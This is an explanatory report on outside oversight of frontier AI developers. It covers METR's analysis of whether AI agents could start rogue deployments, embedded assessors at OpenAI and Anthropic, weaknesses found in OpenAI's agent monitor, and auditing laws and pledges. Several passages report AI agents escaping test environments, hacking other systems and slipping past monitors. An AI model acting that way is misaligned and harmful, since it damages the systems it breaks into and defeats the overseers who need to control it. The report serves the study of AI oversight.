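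METR sorted the evidence as a detective might:

- **Means:** What harmful actions could the agents carry out?
- **Motive:** Might they try?
- **Opportunity:** Would the company's security and monitoring let them succeed?

A rogue deployment needs all three, so strong evidence against any one of them would be reassuring. The three correspond to the inability, trustworthiness and control arguments in a safety case.

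METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop them. This is reassuring mainly because it suggests that a rogue deployment would not last long. METR expected even that reassurance to weaken substantially within months, and it tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

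The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its information. If six companies had joined and two had left after seeing unflattering drafts, readers would still have seen a list of four participants.

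The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR publicly noted a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore cannot learn which of the four companies had the weakest protections.

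METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It stood by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for describing these pressures openly. Still, a company can refuse to take part next time, and METR cannot force it to.

The terms can also vary between projects. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol a month after it published the pilot's results, and this time OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. METR's informal understanding was that the teams were checking only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

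### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's next major assessment looked at one company, Anthropic, in more depth. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up research there. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

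The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the score has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent rate of improvement ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
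| Range under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it previously made in about 23 months. METR judged overall that the rate had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The 1.4 figure could mean that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look too steep. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

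METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work.

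METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public cannot check an important part of the evidence for that conclusion.

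Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing a recipe for faster progress could increase the risk METR was studying. METR was also free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose how much they depended on hidden evidence. But much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it, so another qualified assessor might have reached a different figure from the same documents. One remedy would be to show the full version to somebody with public authority. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorses a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

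Anthropic also controlled what METR could investigate. Halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

### METR's disagreement over a threshold

METR used its access to review what Anthropic had published about the same risk in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

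Such a threshold is useful only if the company notices when a model crosses it. If it notices three months late and progress is twice as fast as before, the company has lost about six months of preparation at the old pace.

METR had also found fault with the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed, because of other evidence that included its own tests, that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Anthropic had used a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

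Both reviews accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the overall risk but rejected part of its reasoning. This is more useful than simple approval, because a company that reaches the right conclusion through poor reasoning may apply the same reasoning to a more dangerous model.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors on 16 November. They are Apollo Research, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave.

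| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | The models' internal activity, studied with Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its monitors missed | Samples of checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records |
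| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and a fuller assessment is intended for early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the limits of the training run and access it has agreed with OpenAI. It has preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors again.

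Goodfire has a different role from the other three because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. It will also publish some findings, but Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. Such work could make models safer without giving the public an independent assessment.

#### What the assessors can publish

Apollo will publish two reports, one on what gets rewarded in training and the other on evaluations, internal use and detection. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

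Transluce also controls the text of its report, subject to redactions. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but that Transluce cannot publish results about such models. This restriction removes much of the public benefit of embedding, since assessors moved inside partly to study models before release. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the management will at least see them.

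Transluce will also publish what further access it requested, whether OpenAI agreed, and how any refusal affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to provide the records of a failed test, for example, readers will know that the records exist and that Transluce did not see them.

#### Talking to employees

OpenAI has approved a list of employees with whom Apollo can speak freely. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

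Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two days. Apollo can publish this if the logs show the gap or OpenAI confirms it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but also gives the company considerable control over the evidence that is hardest to find in documents.

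Employees may hesitate to tell an assessor about a problem even when the rules allow it. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied dealing with outsiders beyond their job mandates and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That is their side of a disputed case, but it may still make employees who have read it more cautious.

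### The pledge and the pilots

Korbak and his colleagues also feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR or give outside assessors much narrower access. A month later, OpenAI kept METR on but did not give the assessors the access Altman had promised. Unlike most employees, they needed permission to speak to most of the staff and lost their access after six weeks. Transluce said its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

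Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the assessors' "very narrow scopes" in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By her reading, only two of the four could really talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that interviews help assessors find their blind spots. Assessors who ask only for documents they already know about may never learn what else to request.

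The limits could also leave the main question unanswered. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and have a way to get formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

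Starting small is reasonable when outsiders will see source code and unreleased models, since a leak could help thieves or competitors. The lack of standards is a weaker excuse, because Altman had set one himself in September and assessors had published their own six days after his pledge.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Stuart Russell and the 2024 Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Many other signatories lead or work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have experience of what evaluators need and also an interest in wider access. The table compares the letter's five conditions with the programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like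 access. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

| Condition | OpenAI's pilots | Anthropic's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors have no other significant business with the company, and no pay that depends on their findings | Transluce takes no payment; Goodfire's role resembles a contractor's | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment; Accenture is a major customer |
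| The company uses several organisations with different expertise | Four assessors | METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| Assessors publish their findings and evidence, with time-limited redactions for a few protected interests | Redactions for confidential information; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models | METR publishes its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
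| Assessors have protection from retaliation and secure funding | Transluce can take disputes to a board committee | METR warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access |
| Access matches that of senior staff who do comparable work | Agreed models and records, with limits on contact with staff | Employee-like by Anthropic's description, though METR lacked unrestricted access in its autumn assessment |

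Anthropic comes closer on access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. METR's November report showed that both terms can hold at once, since METR could publish an uncomfortable conclusion but not most of the best evidence for it.

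The Forum also promotes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Early adopters include METR, SecureBio and Transluce. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, which should help readers decide how much weight to give the results. Documenting restrictions does not remove them, however, and the Forum wants authorities to codify and enforce the minimum conditions.

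### Who pays and who chooses

In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after its accounts proved misleading. US law now bars auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, because a firm that fears losing a large customer may be reluctant to report bad news.

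Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture carries a similar risk. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code.

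Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size could probably survive losing Anthropic's money, but the commercial relationship conflicts with the Forum's first condition. Accenture also sells AI services to other businesses, so a damaging finding about Claude could hurt its sales. In its favour, Accenture knows how large companies use AI and can probably supply more staff than a nonprofit.

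Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better but said that neither exists yet. For example, five developers could each pay $20 million a year into a pool run by a separate body, which would hire the assessors. A developer that disliked a report could not then cancel the assessor's contract.

Refusing payment only partly removes an assessor's dependence on the companies it assesses. Even without payment, METR receives model access and computing credits from companies, and it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An assessor that exists only to study frontier models needs access to them as much as an accounting firm needs fees.

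Companies can also hire the people who assess them. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had received a job offer from the company and declined it. METR disclosed the conflict of interest and assigned a colleague who didn't have one to review that person's work. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and could reduce such problems if those periods are long enough.

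The developer also usually decides which outside assessors get access. OpenAI chose its four assessors. Individual Transluce staff need its approval, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible for anyone who will handle secret models, but a company could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic. A separate body could do the screening instead.

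### What happens after a finding

An assessor inside a company can report a problem but cannot make the company fix it. Anthropic has sometimes responded to METR's criticism, such as by planning changes to its February risk report after METR's review. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR had written that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

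Anthropic did not fully accept that view. In its filing, it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the announcement, but Anthropic could have been preparing it anyway.

METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitored the company's internal AI agents up to 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the patches.

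## Laws and pledges that call for outside checks

OpenAI and Anthropic let outside assessors in voluntarily, and either company can stop doing so. A law, or a public promise that is awkward to break, could make outside checks harder to refuse. Six companies made such a promise at the White House on 29 September 2026. The European Union, the US testing centre CAISI and California have each taken a different approach.

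### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive wrote the draft. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it.

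Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the four commitments:

- **Internal controls:** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also ensures that they do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team:** Staff check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
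- **An outside auditor or evaluator:** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- **A board committee:** Independent directors receive reports from the staff and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company should form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies made a weaker commitment on the board committee, which they "will aim" to have meet by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for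 external auditor*.

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they need to have standards to be audited against. An auditor could spend January learning how the company works, but the first audit has no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and receive the report in 2029 without breaking any rule on timing.

The accord also has no test standard. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a company designs a monitor to check 5% of the work its models do internally. If the monitor checks 5%, it is operating as intended, even if a model could do serious damage in the other 95%.

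No agency enforces the accord, and a company that breaks it faces no set penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company might be sued for deceiving its customers if it falsely advertised an independent audit, but probably not if it openly dismissed its auditor.

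Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), and the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its commitments into law. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Such a board could provide the enforcement the accord lacks if it had the power to investigate companies, but Trump did not name any members.

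### Five questions for four schemes

The table compares the accord with three other schemes. The EU's AI Act is a binding law, and developers can comply with it by following a voluntary Code of Practice. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. California's SB 53 is a state law that mainly requires developers to disclose what they do.

| Question | White House accord | EU AI Act and Code | CAISI agreements | California's SB 53 |
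|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The company, and an auditor it hires | The developer and, under the Code, outside evaluators; the European Commission can also test | CAISI, sometimes with other government experts | The developer; outsiders only if it chooses |
| At what stage? | Training and use, with no date for the audit | Before release and while the model is on the market | Before and after release | Before release and during internal use |
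| Against what standard? | The company's own controls | State-of-the-art methods, with risk limits the developer sets | No published pass mark | The developer's own published framework |
| Who sees the result? | The company's board committee | The Commission's AI Office; the public sometimes gets a summary | The developer and the government | The public gets a summary; a state office gets reports on internal use |
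| Does a failure stop release? | Only if the company decides so | The developer should hold back a model with unacceptable risk, and the Commission can restrict it | No | No |

### Europe: strong powers, no certificate

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, unless the developer can show otherwise. Developers must test these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial attacks, but the Act does not require them to use outside testers. Signatories to the July 2025 Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for each systemic risk.

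Developers can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already been through the process. They must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, so this exception should rarely cover a company's most capable new model.

Developers can also skip the outside evaluation if they look for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. This exception is more worrying, because few organisations can do the work and a developer that offered poor terms might get no applicants.

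OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, which meant declining the Code's commitment to outside evaluation, but it later promised the White House that it would use an outside auditor. Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the EU's AI Act in some other way.

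Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", August 2026). It can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation and can demand access to a model's source code. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so it would usually act after the release.

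The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests ("EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports").

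The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for "testing in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into a real company has plainly acted in the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and these companies meant their tests to stay inside one. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has less power over an unreleased model that has already attacked someone than over a harmless one on sale. Their argument is weaker where the tests involved models that customers could already use.

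### CAISI and the secret framework

CAISI tests models itself, so a developer cannot choose a lenient auditor. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models not yet released. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow for tests in classified settings.

The May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Those date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Microsoft lets the government test its models but has not joined the pledge to hire an auditor.

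A developer can release its model regardless of what CAISI finds. The government can restrict a model in other ways, as it did with Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak, but developers cannot tell in advance which test results would lead to a similar order.

Trump created another voluntary review on 2 June 2026, this time for cyber abilities. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. The government uses a classified process to decide when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The reviews may build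 on CAISI's existing evaluations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Officials finished the framework for these reviews by 1 August, but the White House had no plans to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Several leading companies had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that uninvited companies might have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

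Keeping test questions secret is reasonable because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers, but that does not justify hiding the rules of the review. A driving examiner can keep the route secret while everyone knows which mistakes fail a candidate. With the rules hidden, the public could not tell what standards a model had met if the government announced that it had passed.

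### California: publish and report

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside assessors were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

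A developer that used no outside assessors could comply with the law by disclosing that. If it lies about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for companies of this size, though the publicity might hurt them more. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks, since they can be penalized for breaking them.

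In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An early version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030. The legislature dropped that requirement before it passed the bill.

### What would an auditor measure?

An auditor with full access and the power to block a release would still need a standard, like the one bicycle helmet makers have. In one of the US tests, a helmet with a dummy head inside falls about two metres onto a flat steel anvil, and it fails if the head's acceleration exceeds 300 times that of gravity. The pass mark is public, and anyone with the equipment can repeat the test.

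Official bodies are still describing how to test AI properly. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until 31 March 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

Even with a simple pass mark, whether a model passes can depend on what the certificate covers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 safety questions correctly and the pass mark is 75%. The model passes if the certificate covers only those 100 questions. If it covers all questions of that kind, the model might not meet the pass mark, because another 100 questions might have been harder or easier and its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%.

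NIST recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model for such problems. One kind treats each answer as a contest between the model's ability and the question's difficulty, roughly like this:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer. The evaluator estimates how much difficulty varies between questions and uses that to calculate how far the score might shift on new questions. NIST applied this approach to 22 frontier models' results on three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

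Two other NIST projects deal with problems that have already affected safety tests. One is a draft guide to measuring *uplift*, the extra ability a person gains from using AI, as in the laboratory trial with 153 novices. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027. The other is a testing programme that keeps its questions hidden from developers, so models cannot have memorised the answers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will begin with models that interpret images as well as text.

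Government AI institutes from several countries also work together on testing, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their guidance of July 2026, Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), leaves out:

- how evaluators should build their own tests
- how to interpret the results
- red teaming and other tests of safeguards
- tests of agents that use tools or carry out long tasks

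Starting with the simplest tests makes sense because the institutes are most likely to agree on them, and the document refers readers to other guides on agents. But certifying a frontier agent would require most of what the institutes left out. For example, without an agreed way to interpret results, two institutes could run the same test correctly and still disagree about whether the model passed.

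AI companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification. The certificate covers procedures such as assessing risks and assigning responsibility for them, but a company could follow all of these procedures and still build a dangerous model.

### The dispute over mandatory audits

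Critics of mandatory audits worry that the audits would reassure people too much. The French company PIP sold breast implants carrying a European safety mark to several hundred thousand women, and for years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland regularly inspected PIP's quality system but did not test the implants, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before visits. An auditor under the White House accord could make the same mistake by checking a company's controls without testing its models.

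A certificate that gives false assurance does more damage if it also protects the company in court. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that private bodies certify AI developers and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) takes the opposite approach, with liability for severe harm as the backstop for other rules and no blanket exemption.

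Another worry is capture, in which the auditors come to serve the companies they audit. The institute counts roughly five frontier developers, so an audit firm with all five as clients would lose a fifth of its customers by offending one. The developers also employ many of the people who know enough to write the standards. Zuckerberg's role in drafting the accord shows how easily a company can shape the rules it will follow.

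The cost looks manageable for large developers. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company at California's $500 million threshold. The same bill could ruin a start-up, but a threshold like California's would exempt most start-ups. Delay is a bigger problem than cost when companies release new versions every few weeks.

Policymakers could limit the delay with a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release but let the developer go ahead if CAISI did not finish in time. CAISI could not block a release even if it did finish. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing and tools. That is a serious limitation for a centre with such a small budget. The institute also suggested that, because there are so few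 developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

Supporters of mandatory audits cite the Boeing 737 MAX as evidence against letting companies certify their own products. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Investigators later found that the regulator had not fully understood a new flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

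Volkswagen's diesel cars offer an even closer comparison with AI. The company equipped about 11 million cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. University researchers found higher emissions when they tested the cars on the road. The case supports independent testing, but it also shows that a mandatory test can fail if the product can detect it.

These scandals show that both self-certification and outside certification can fail, but not which fails more often. A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence on how to design audits. Industrial plants there already had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe changing this system for some of 473 plants by assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from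 a central pool, and sending other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements.

Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. The new auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. This is strong evidence that the choice of who hires and pays an auditor can matter more than whether an audit is mandatory. The accord and the EU Code both leave that choice to the developer.

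AI audits would be harder to police this way. An inspector in Gujarat could check an auditor's work by measuring the same chimney again. But two honest teams that test the same AI model with different tools can get very different results, as METR did when it measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with two scaffolds. Until evaluators agree on how to run a test, a second measurement often won't show whether the first auditor was careless, dishonest or using another method.
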